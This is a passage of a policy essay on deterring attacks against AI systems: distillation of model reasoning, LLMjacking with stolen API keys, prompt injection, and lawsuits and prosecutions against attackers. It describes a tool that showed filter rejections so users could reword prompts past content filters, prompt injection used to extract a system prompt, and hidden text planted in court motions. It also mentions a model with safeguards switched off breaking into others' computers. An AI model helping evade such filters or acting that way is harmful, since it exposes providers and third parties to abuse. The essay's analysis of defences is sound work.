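Longer conversations and new tools make new attacks on a language model possible, so the list of attacks isn't fixed. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the list keeps growing, the defender can eventually repair each attack even though some attack still works at every moment. A provider therefore can't count on ever removing all the flaws, and it is more practical to make searching for them unprofitable.

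To study this, they use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The provider first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them after an attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search. A much simplified version of the attacker's calculation is

expected profit = q × w × d − s

where q is the chance of finding a flaw, w is what the flaw earns per day, d is the number of days before the provider closes it, and s is the cost of searching.

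Suppose a search costs $3,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw worth $2,000 a day. OpenAI first saw the July campaign 27 days before it ended. If the flaw stays open that long, the attacker expects a profit of $2,400. If the provider closes it in ten days, the attacker expects to lose $1,000. If the provider instead cut the attacker's chance of success to 5% by finding more flaws itself beforehand, the attacker would expect to lose $300 even with the flaw open for 27 days.

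Fast repair can therefore deter an attacker who cares about money, but it does less against one who searches for a way in regardless of profit. In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten a break-in without making it less likely, which helps little if the attacker needs only an hour.

### Withholding the reasoning

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains why providers focus on limiting what copiers collect. A copy's capability depends partly on how many answers its maker can obtain and partly on the computing power available for training. Reasoning is the most valuable part of those answers, and providers now show users only a summary of it or hide it entirely.

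Anthropic tested how much it helps a copier to see a model's full reasoning instead of summaries by training models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, according to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. A model trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries are clearly worse training material, but a copier who gets only summaries can still build a model that programs fairly well.

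OpenAI ran a similar experiment on cybersecurity tasks. It trained one copy of a model on exact reasoning and another on summaries and final answers. According to 新智元, the copy trained on exact reasoning generally did better. After a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, that copy still did better when both had the most computing power to think with, but the copy trained on summaries did slightly better when they had less. Withholding reasoning thus seems to reduce the copier's gain without eliminating it.

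OpenAI's November report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, describes defences against extraction that combine changes to the model with filters and account enforcement. In internal tests, six AI models attacked the system to try to obtain protected reasoning. Their average success rate for reasoning from earlier in a conversation fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current turn, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

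Even a 0.2% success rate does not give complete protection, because an attacker can use a program to keep trying. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 500 on average for one success, compared with about two at a 54% success rate. At 1 cent an attempt, the average cost of a success rises from about 2 cents to $5. This works only if attackers pay for failed attempts. Anthropic had stopped charging for requests that its safeguards blocked, but on 24 September 2026 it resumed charging where a safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. It also imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying.

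Of the measures discussed here, these charges come closest to the small, certain and prompt penalty Beccaria recommended, though they matter little to someone using a stolen key. They also penalize honest customers whose requests are blocked by mistake. If honest customers send ten million requests a day, an error rate just under 0.1% would block almost 10,000 of those requests and bill the customers for them.

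Hiding reasoning also has a downside for customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents that work for long periods without help. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and someone who can't see it may not step in until the agent has deleted something. A summary helps only if it includes the step where the trouble started. Providers could reduce this problem by showing full reasoning to customers whose identity they have checked, though those accounts would then be worth more to copiers.

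### Altering the answers

A more aggressive option is to give suspected copiers answers that harm the model they are training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposed a way to do this with reasoning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates according to their probability. The method changes the choice by giving each candidate a score, roughly

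score = log(probability) + λ × h

where h estimates how much a model trained on that token would suffer. If λ is zero, the model writes normally. As λ rises, the text becomes more harmful to a copier, but it also moves further from what the model would otherwise have written, so its quality may fall.

Altered answers can deter copiers only if copiers know about them. Otherwise, copiers waste money on bad training data but have no reason to stop. Copiers who know may distrust everything they collect, but they can also start checking for altered answers. The US agencies' September advisory found that copiers were already testing whether providers had changed a model's behaviour to frustrate them. One simple check would be to send the same questions from an ordinary-looking account and compare the answers.

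Secretly corrupting answers also makes mistakes unusually hard to correct. A legitimate customer who gets subtly worse reasoning may blame the model or, worse, rely on the answer, whereas a customer banned by mistake knows about the ban and can complain. So refusing a suspicious request seems better than corrupting the answer, unless the evidence against the account is very strong.

### What Anthropic's safeguards achieved

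Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that the company's new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The safeguards combine the restrictions on reasoning with a two-stage classifier (software that detects and blocks extraction attempts), tighter limits, charges and bans. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. In the earlier example, an account sending 100 exchanges an hour would reach the break-even point of 200 exchanges after two hours.

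Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. This is a better measure than the number of accounts banned because it counts what attackers obtain, but it still depends on how much of the extraction Anthropic detects. If Anthropic used to detect all of it and now detects a quarter, a recorded fall of 95% would be a real fall of 80%.

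Even an accurate count would not measure how much ability copiers have lost. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure, because training on a stronger model's answers is difficult and sometimes makes the model being trained worse. A laboratory that chooses its data well could lose 90% of the reasoning but much less than 90% of the benefit. It may also have kept everything it collected before the safeguards were in place.

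Anthropic warned that distillers could turn to models with weaker protection. There are no figures yet on how many did, but switching would be easy. During the campaign that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Providers would have to pool their counts to measure how many distillers switch.

Some providers may welcome distillers' traffic, because distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue from trillions of tokens by turning them away. A less careful competitor could earn that money by not blocking them, at least until its own model was worth copying.

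Still, the October figures suggest that one provider can greatly reduce what distillers take from it without identifying or punishing the people involved. This weakens the most pessimistic view, which Uren (2026) expressed in July in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, that the United States could not defeat the network of companies and resellers behind distillation. That may still be true of the network as a whole.

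### A delayed model in China

The first sign that safeguards had affected a copier's products came in late November. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is a Chinese developer that Anthropic accuses of distilling the cyber abilities of leading US models. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 26 November 2026) cites two anonymous people who said the company had missed that target. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were "partly" responsible.

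This is weak evidence that the safeguards caused the delay. Only one person blamed them, nobody said how much of the delay they had caused, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. GLM-5.5 has roughly three trillion parameters, and a model of that size could run late for many reasons. The same person expected new US restrictions on computing power to delay the release further. Still, the person's explanation fits the timing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's measures, and a developer would probably fall behind schedule if it had planned around data it could no longer get.

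Z.AI kept releasing models. Three days before the report, it launched GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times as large. If the safeguards encouraged the company to work more on its own designs, they moved it from copying to competing, the kind of displacement Bentham would have welcomed.

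## Suing the attackers

An AI provider can ban an account or cancel a key itself, but it needs a court order to make a hosting company reveal who rents a server or to take a website away from its owner. The victim can sue without waiting for the police, and needs less proof than a prosecutor.

### What a lawsuit adds to a ban

In American federal courts, a plaintiff normally can't demand records until the two sides have met to plan the case, which is impossible when the defendants are anonymous. Judges can make an exception, as in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-10*, where the judge let Microsoft subpoena three internet companies before that meeting, and then anyone else identified through their records. Microsoft could use the responses only to identify the defendants.

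A court can also act against a business that keeps operating despite bans. internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026) describes a ring that sold code-signing certificates, which mark a program as trustworthy to Windows. Microsoft alleged that the sellers had opened more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to get the certificates. The ring used shell companies and forged government IDs to pass identity checks, and its customers used the certificates to disguise malware. Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the sales continued. In May 2026 a New York judge cited that failure as a reason to intervene, and ordered a domain registrar and a hosting company to keep the ring's domain out of its control.

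Victims often ask for the first order in secret. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order without telling the defendants, who might otherwise move their site before anyone could seize it.

The victim can also claim damages. Attackers abroad may never pay them, but this can help the victim get an injunction, which requires showing harm that money won't repair. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), a case about a network of hijacked devices called BadBox 2.0, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that the defendants probably wouldn't obey a judgment for money, and treated that as a reason to grant the injunction.

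### When the defendants live abroad

An American domain registry has to obey an American court, even if the hacker using the domain is abroad and ignores the court. Every .org and .net address depends on a registry in Reston, Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) against the LLMjacking group Storm-2139 argued that defendants in Iran and Vietnam had chosen to do business in Virginia by using such addresses. If the judge disagreed, Microsoft could fall back on a federal rule that covers foreigners with enough ties to the United States as a whole.

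A suit against people abroad is worth bringing mainly when they depend on something a court can seize. Suppose a reseller steals $5,000 of AI access a day, a lawsuit costs $300,000, and seizing the reseller's site stops the thefts for 20 days. The seizure saves $100,000, so suing leaves the victim $200,000 worse off. But if the court's order also covers replacement sites, and each further seizure costs only $10,000 and saves as much as the first, seizing the third replacement puts the victim ahead. This assumes that the suit yields no damages and deters nobody.

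Some American courts make repeat seizures easier. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, describes several in which a court monitor lets Microsoft take down a group's new sites as they appear. In a case against Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft sued in December 2021, the monitor stayed in place until June 2025. This arrangement is useful against attackers who are expected to return, although the need for it suggests that the first seizure didn't persuade them to stop.

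Winning the case itself may change little. In December 2019, Microsoft sued two unidentified hackers from Thallium, a group linked to North Korea. They never responded, so the court gave Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction (*Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2021). Microsoft received no damages, according to NK News' *Microsoft won a lawsuit against North Korean hackers* (2021).

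Foreign defendants do sometimes appear. SDNY Blog describes the case of two men whom Google accused of running a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They persuaded a New York judge to cancel a first default, arguing that Google had not properly served them and that the court had no power over them, but they later lost by default.

### Microsoft against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to make images its rules forbid. It concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several companies and built two programs to exploit them. One, called de3u, gave users a simple form for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL-E model. It also showed when a filter had rejected a prompt, which helped users find wording that would get through. The other program relayed their requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft counted thousands of harmful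 images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. It filed the suit under seal, so the defendants had no warning (Akin, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, 2025). The judge granted a restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft seized a website that the group relied on. The court papers became public on 10 January 2025 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024).

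The amended complaint makes seven claims:

| Claim | What Microsoft alleged |
|---|---|
| CFAA | The defendants entered its computers with stolen keys and caused damage and loss |
| Copyright law, circumvention | They got past the key check and content filters that protect Microsoft's software |
| Copyright law, trafficking | They supplied other people with tools for doing so |
| Trademark law | They distributed images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source |
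| RICO, the federal racketeering law | They ran a joint enterprise based on fraud |
| Trespass to chattels | They used Microsoft's computers without permission |
| Tortious interference | They drained the accounts of customers who had contracts with Microsoft |

The stolen keys make this an easy hacking case, but the copyright claims carry the most definite penalty. Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million under either copyright claim. It also asked for triple damages under RICO. But if a reseller in Iran sees only a one in 1,000 chance of ever paying, the expected penalty is $6,250 even on a $6.25 million judgment.

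The complaint also alleges that the group used the stolen keys until at least September 2024, three months before the lawsuit, and would have continued if Microsoft hadn't cancelled and replaced them. Microsoft had therefore stopped the use of those keys without a court, but it could use the suit to remove the group's website and identify its members.

### The members turn on each other

The group noticed the lawsuit at once. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reproduces posts in which members guessed who the unnamed defendants were. One linked to what appeared to be the LinkedIn profile of a member known as "Fiz". Others published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, which is a risk of suing that a provider doesn't face when it bans an account.

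Some people, including suspected members, wrote to the lawyers to blame somebody else. One person emailed them the day after the court papers became public and told them to look for "drago". CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes another informant, who described a chat server offering Azure access for over $100 and complained that "the old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything". These tips may be false, since the senders had reasons to hurt rivals and protect themselves, but they gave investigators leads that a ban would probably not have produced.

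On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four people, including "Fiz" and "Drago", and said the four were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It described a network in which creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, and users made the images. It had also identified a person in Illinois and another in Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the Illinois defendant for the same reason but kept the right to sue again.

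The two suspects whom American police could most easily arrest were not publicly named, at least at first. Withholding their names makes sense if prosecutors were likely to charge them, but otherwise it meant that the people easiest to punish were treated most lightly. Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

### How the case ended

There is little sign that the lawsuit led to any punishment beyond the seizure and the publicity. Microsoft's list of cases, which runs to June 2026, reports that the company seized the domains used to sell access and that it cut off the group's revenue. The list mentions no judgment, damages or arrests.

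The lack of a judgment against Storm-2139 on the list is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the list also leaves out the judgment Microsoft won against Thallium. The lack of arrests is stronger evidence, because Microsoft would have had good reason to advertise them. It reports arrests in Nigeria linked to RaccoonO365, a phishing service it sued in 2025, and prison sentences in Egypt for members of Fake ONNX, another phishing business. Prosecutors may still be working on the Storm-2139 case in secret, since investigations across several countries can take years.

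Microsoft also hoped to set a precedent, but a default judgment would be a weak one because nobody would have argued the other side. This weakness matters most for the claim that getting past a content filter violates copyright law, which a defendant with a good lawyer might well contest.

### LLMjacking after the lawsuit

Microsoft said it was suing partly to deter others from abusing its AI, and it described the reactions within the group as evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact". The reactions are evidence of fear, but frightened people can keep attacking, and Microsoft published no count of attacks before and after the suit.

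The group's relay software stayed in use after the lawsuit. Sysdig found that the tool was still popular in early 2025, in versions that other people had copied and changed. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, and the author of one copy added support for it the next day, 11 days after the court papers became public. A relay running the software already held 55 DeepSeek keys. Seizing a website doesn't remove code that other people have already downloaded, and those people may have no connection to the defendants. It is unclear whether any of the four named people returned to the trade.

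Others were certainly in the business a year later. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reported 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes the supply chain behind them. One operation scanned the internet for exposed AI systems, a second tested those systems, and a marketplace resold access to more than 30 providers' models at a discount. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, October 2026) relayed the security company Bitsight's findings on an automated hacking tool that ran on stolen keys and was for sale on criminal forums.

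Google's investigators described a more organised trade that November. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some criminals now specialise in breaking in and others in reselling the access. Google expects LLMjacking to become more popular with criminals than cryptojacking, in which they use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an attacker who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, about 17 a second. Another attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to avoid controls, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing.

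That attacker was cautious about the victim's security controls. Someone under restrictive deterrence would also be cautious, but there is no sign that this attacker was worried about legal action.

Prices are another rough test. If lawsuits frightened sellers away, the remaining ones should be able to charge more. The server in the email to Microsoft's lawyers listed Azure access at over $100 in early 2025, while the reseller in Google's figures offered unlimited use for $60 a month. These are only two offers, for different products, and AI became much cheaper in between, but they don't suggest a shortage of sellers.

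The lawsuit may still have deterred some people. The number of companies with keys worth stealing grew quickly, so the trade might have grown even faster without the suit. But the evidence for a general deterrent effect is very weak. There is better evidence that the suit disrupted one group and, for at least a few weeks, made its members distrust each other.

### Defendants within reach

Lawsuits should deter attackers more when they are identifiable, employed and have something to lose. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in a Massachusetts federal court. OpenEvidence accused a Pathway founder of signing in with someone else's professional ID number and then using prompt injection to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape the AI's answers.

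OpenEvidence knew whom to sue, and the defendants answered in court. Most attacks on AI systems go unpunished because one of these conditions is missing. But it was unsettled whether such instructions are secret, and OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim before any ruling. The lawsuit also didn't stop Doximity, a larger American network for doctors, from buying Pathway later that year. Competitors could learn from the case that using such prompts can lead to legal bills, but not that a court will punish it.

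ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had more direct leverage over its alleged attacker because he was its intern. It fired him in August 2024 for allegedly sabotaging the training of its AI models, and informed his university. That November it sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The case concerns a model in training, not a deployed system, but a company would have much the same leverage over an insider who tampered with what a deployed model learns.

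A claim of that size is a severe threat to an intern, and the employer can usually work out who had access. ByteDance also dismissed him quickly, without needing a court. It is unclear whether ByteDance won any money, and the intern's career suffered less than the company may have hoped. A month after the suit, a paper with him as lead author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

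Lawsuits are likely to deter an AI company's own employees sooner than its competitors, at least until courts have decided a few cases about prompts. The company can dismiss an employee on the evidence it has, while a competitor will hire lawyers and contest every unsettled point of law.

### A phishing service that closed within days

The quickest apparent success was a lawsuit outside AI. In November 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed people over Lighthouse, a phishing kit that criminals in China sold by subscription. Its customers sent text messages about undelivered parcels or unpaid road tolls, with links to fake websites that collected people's card details. Google said there were more than a million victims in over 120 countries.

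The day after announcing the suit, Google said that Lighthouse had shut down. A message from the service blamed a blocked cloud server and promised to restore it as soon as possible. If the message was honest, Lighthouse closed because its operators had lost their server, not because the suit had deterred them. It is unclear how long Lighthouse stayed closed. In any case, its customers had alternatives, such as Darcula, a similar kit. Google sued the people behind it in December.

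In its list, Microsoft claims a more measurable effect for the suit against Storm-1152, a business in Vietnam that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. After Microsoft seized its infrastructure, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. The list doesn't include the period the figure covers, and Microsoft improved its detection as part of the same operation, so the lawsuit can't be credited with the whole fall. But distillation campaigns need cheap false accounts, and a fall of that size would raise their costs even if the suit didn't frighten the sellers.

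The Fake ONNX case came closest to lasting punishment. In November 2024, Microsoft and its partner used an American lawsuit to seize 240 of the business's domains, and they publicly named its alleged leader. In February 2026, an Egyptian criminal court sentenced him and other members to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000.

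## Prosecuting the attackers

A criminal court imposed the prison sentences in the Fake ONNX case, and Microsoft's lawsuit could not have led to them. A company that sues an attacker can win money or an injunction, and in rare cases get a home searched, but it can't have anyone imprisoned for the attack.

### What criminal law adds

A search warrant lets police take an attacker's computer before its owner knows about the investigation. The computer may hold stolen keys, a customer list and messages that prove intent. It can also help show who was using an internet connection, which a network address alone does not reveal. A plaintiff can demand the same files in a lawsuit, but the defendant has time to delete them.

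Criminal law can also reach attackers abroad through extradition. Navinder Sarao traded on American futures markets from his parents' house in London and misled other traders with orders he meant to cancel. British police arrested him in April 2015 at the request of the United States, and he pleaded guilty in Chicago in November 2016. Extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and Sarao's lawyers argued unsuccessfully that his conduct wasn't a crime in England. The same argument might succeed for someone who jailbreaks or distils a model, because the law on both is unsettled.

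The UN Convention against Cybercrime is meant to make it easier to extradite suspects and exchange evidence. Argentieri, a former head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, predicted in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks* that the convention would make it much harder for Russia, China and Iran to shield hackers. That prediction seems optimistic when the hackers work for those governments.

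Prison also punishes people who have too little money to pay damages. Suppose a reseller of stolen keys has $20,000 in savings. A court can award $5 million in damages, but the reseller can lose only $20,000. A 15-month prison term might cost the same person $4,000 a month in earnings, and they might have paid another $4,000 a month to stay free, so the term is equivalent to losing $120,000. At a 0.75% chance of punishment, using prison instead of damages raises the expected penalty from $150 to $900, which is still trivial if the thefts bring in $50,000.

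In return, the victim gives up control, because prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. A company that wants a reseller's website taken down within a week is better off suing.

### The cases so far

The table lists public convictions for the main kinds of attack on AI systems as of 5 December 2026. It could miss sealed cases and cases that only local media reported.

| Conduct | Known convictions |
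|---|---|
| Prompt injection or jailbreaking | None |
| Using or reselling stolen model access | None |
| Distillation | None |
| Spreading poisoned AI tools | Ryan Kramer: one year and three months in prison |
| Stealing AI technology from its developer | Linwei Ding: one day less than a year in prison |

In the Connecticut ruling on prompt injection, a judge in a civil case sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, for hiding white text in his motions. Bush and Gray report that the judge noticed odd gaps while reading the motions on paper. Nobody had to trace the hidden text to its author because Elliott had filed the motions himself.

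Resellers of stolen access are harder to find. Cohen and Fogel traced Operation Bizarre Bazaar to someone who goes by "Hecker", "Sakuya" or "LiveGamer101", but police would have to identify the person behind those aliases before making an arrest. The law is less of an obstacle. Password trafficking is the charge that best fits selling keys, and a federal jury convicted Sohaib Akhter of it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. His case concerned deleted government databases, not AI.

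Prosecutors' priorities may explain some of the gaps. Every AI case in Argentieri's speech involved a crime committed with AI, such as making sexual images of children. Two defence lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government's *Rising AI-Related Sophisticated Crimes May Invite More DOJ Focus* (2025) expected more prosecutions over financial fraud, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse and false claims about AI products, but did not mention attacks on AI systems. The June 2026 executive order also emphasises crimes committed with AI, and it could even turn prosecutors' attention to AI companies. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) warns that a developer might be criminally reckless if it switches off a model's safeguards for a hacking test and the model then breaks into someone else's computers.

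### A poisoned art tool

In early 2024, Kramer lured victims by posting a program online that supposedly made AI art. 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* describes it as an extension for ComfyUI, a popular interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion. A malicious file in the program gave him access to the computers of at least three people. One worked for Disney, and Kramer used that person's passwords to download about 1.1 terabytes of company data. He then threatened the employee while posing as a Russian hacktivist group, and published the data when the employee didn't answer.

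A Santa Clarita man who hacked a Disney employee's computer pleaded guilty to accessing a computer to obtain information and to threatening to damage a protected computer. Each charge carried up to five years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*. MyNewsLA reports that he was sentenced in 2026 to a year and three months, an eighth of the combined ten-year maximum.

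Neither charge depended on AI. Kramer would have faced the same ones if he had hidden the file in a video game, so prosecutors already have the charges they need against people who spread malware through AI tools. The case does not help them prosecute someone who corrupts a model's training data from their own website.

### Two engineers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models, not the models themselves. While still at Google, he founded an AI company in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

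In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge sentenced him to 12 months minus a day, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

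Each trade secret count carried up to ten years. Ding's lawyers asked for six months at most, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and that he never built a product from the files. Other defendants will probably try this argument, because someone who copies a file leaves the owner with the original. Ding may also have been easier to catch than most. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, he was sentenced more than four years after he first copied files, much later than the prompt punishment Beccaria wanted.

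The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, began much faster. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there. Police arrested him on 9 October. The FBI said he held a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia (Gioino, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, 2026), so he might have left the country if the investigation had been slower.

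Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting conversations, and his trial should start in January 2027. A judge first held him without bail as a flight risk, then agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond with an electronic tag. In a motion quoted in 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), his lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming the investigation was over. By then he had spent more than six weeks in jail without a trial. This supports Nagin's point that an arrest is a burden in itself, though that burden also falls on innocent defendants.

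### Why insiders face better odds of being caught

Kramer, Ding and Alfozan all lived in California, so prosecutors did not need to extradite them. Ding and Alfozan also worked for the companies they allegedly targeted. Employers have building cameras, upload logs and a list of everyone with access, so they can name a suspect without a series of subpoenas.

The earlier example put the chance of linking an attack to a person at 10% and the chance that the person is within reach at 30%. If those figures are 80% and 90% for an employee, and the chances of detection and conviction both stay at 50%, then

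p = 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.18

The insider's 18% chance of punishment is 24 times the outsider's 0.75%, and twice the 9% at which the insider's attack stops being worthwhile. The same law can therefore deter a company's engineers and have almost no effect on a reseller abroad. Engineers can learn something about their own risk from Ding's case, but a reseller in another country can learn little from it because Ding worked at Google.

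Three cases are too few to show that insiders carry out most attacks, and the people prosecuted tend to be those who are easy to catch. The cases also have little to do with the attacks a deployed AI system faces every day. Kramer broke into the computers of people who wanted an art tool, Ding took plans for training systems, and Alfozan is accused of recording meetings.

### People who fooled other machines

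Prosecutors have more experience with people who deceive automated systems to make money. Eric Jaklitsch, from New Jersey, used wigs and fake driving licences to get past facial recognition run by ID.me, an identity-checking company, and claimed unemployment benefits in other people's names. He went to prison for fraud, and California's loss was the same whether he had deceived a person or a program.

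Sarao's offence, spoofing, is a closer parallel to prompt injection. A spoofer might want to sell five futures contracts at $101 when the market price is $100. The spoofer places large orders to buy, and other traders' programs treat these as a sign of demand and raise their bids. The five contracts sell at $101, and the spoofer cancels the large orders. Each order is a message that the spoofer was allowed to send, and the harm comes from how a program interprets it.

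Congress banned spoofing by name in 2010. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used a program that placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. It earned him about $1.4 million in under three months of 2011. A Chicago jury convicted him in 2015, in the first criminal trial under the ban, and he received three years in prison. Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have accepted them. The appeals court found that he never wanted the large ones to trade. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders went through, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

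A provider could use the same kind of evidence against a distiller. One request for a model's reasoning proves little, but a pattern across thousands can show what the sender wanted. Congress had removed some of the doubt about whether spoofing was a crime, but it has not done so for prompt injection.

Sarao, who cooperated extensively with prosecutors, forfeited about $12.9 million. He had spent four months in a British jail, and in 2020 a judge added only a year of home detention.

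It is hard to tell whether these cases deterred other spoofers. JPMorgan admitted in 2020 that traders on its precious metals desk had spoofed from 2008 to 2016, so some continued for about five years after the ban took effect and well over a year after prosecutors charged Coscia. They were identifiable employees with careers to lose, so the threat should have worked better on them than on most attackers. Exchanges record every order, so one could count spoofing before and after these cases. But a count of obvious spoofing would miss spoofers who switched to smaller orders or slower cancellations, making restrictive deterrence look like full deterrence.

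### Who is deceived when a program is?

Fraud normally requires a lie, and defendants can argue that no one can lie to a machine. In September 2024 federal prosecutors charged the musician Michael Smith with using bots to play AI-generated songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. The scheme did not require any employee of a streaming service to believe that a person was listening to each song. But prosecutors accused Smith of misleading the companies through false accounts. The victims included other musicians, because the services pay royalties from a shared pool.

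In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange on which software approved the loans. He traded with himself to inflate the price of an asset, then borrowed against it. A New York jury convicted him in April 2024, but the judge overturned the verdict in May 2025. Two counts failed because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. On the third count, wire fraud, the judge found no proof of a false statement, since the exchange was automatic and had no rule against what Eisenberg did. Prosecutors appealed.

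That ruling doesn't mean it is legal to defraud a program. An AI provider also has rules that Mango Markets lacked, including terms that forbid false accounts and copying. If a distiller lies to open accounts, wire fraud might therefore be a better charge than hacking. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that obtaining money or property through an important lie can be fraud even if the defendant did not mean to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to convince a court that a model's answers are property, and that the provider would have cared about the truth.

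Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to respond to communications, with or without human intervention. Someone who lied to an AI agent to get a refund would therefore struggle to argue in an English court that this wasn't fraud because no human was deceived.

### Whether convicted hackers come back

There is little evidence on whether hackers reoffend, and the famous cases conflict. In 2015 a Finnish court convicted Julius Kivimäki of more than 50,000 computer break-ins that he committed as a teenager, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. In 2024 another court sentenced him to six years and three months for stealing psychotherapy records and blackmailing the patients. He appealed that judgment. Robert Morris, by contrast, received probation for releasing an early internet worm in 1988 and later became a professor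 at MIT.

Seizing a hacker's computer, like banning an account, may stop them only until they find a replacement. In 2022, Arion Kurtaj, a teenage member of the Lapsus$ hacking gang, was on bail and staying in a hotel under police protection. Police had taken his laptop, but he broke into the games company Rockstar using a phone, the hotel television and a streaming stick.

People remember hackers who return to commit spectacular attacks, so a list of cases exaggerates reoffending. Reconviction rates understate it. If 40% of convicted hackers attack again and police catch a tenth of those, the reconviction rate for hacking is 4%, and a court might wrongly conclude that punishment had deterred nearly everyone.

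Nagin's review of research on other crimes gives little reason to expect a short prison term to change a hacker's behaviour. Supervised release may deter more effectively, at least while it lasts. A judge can let probation officers monitor an offender's computers, which raises the chance of catching a new offence and reminds the offender of that risk.

### Police visits and diversion

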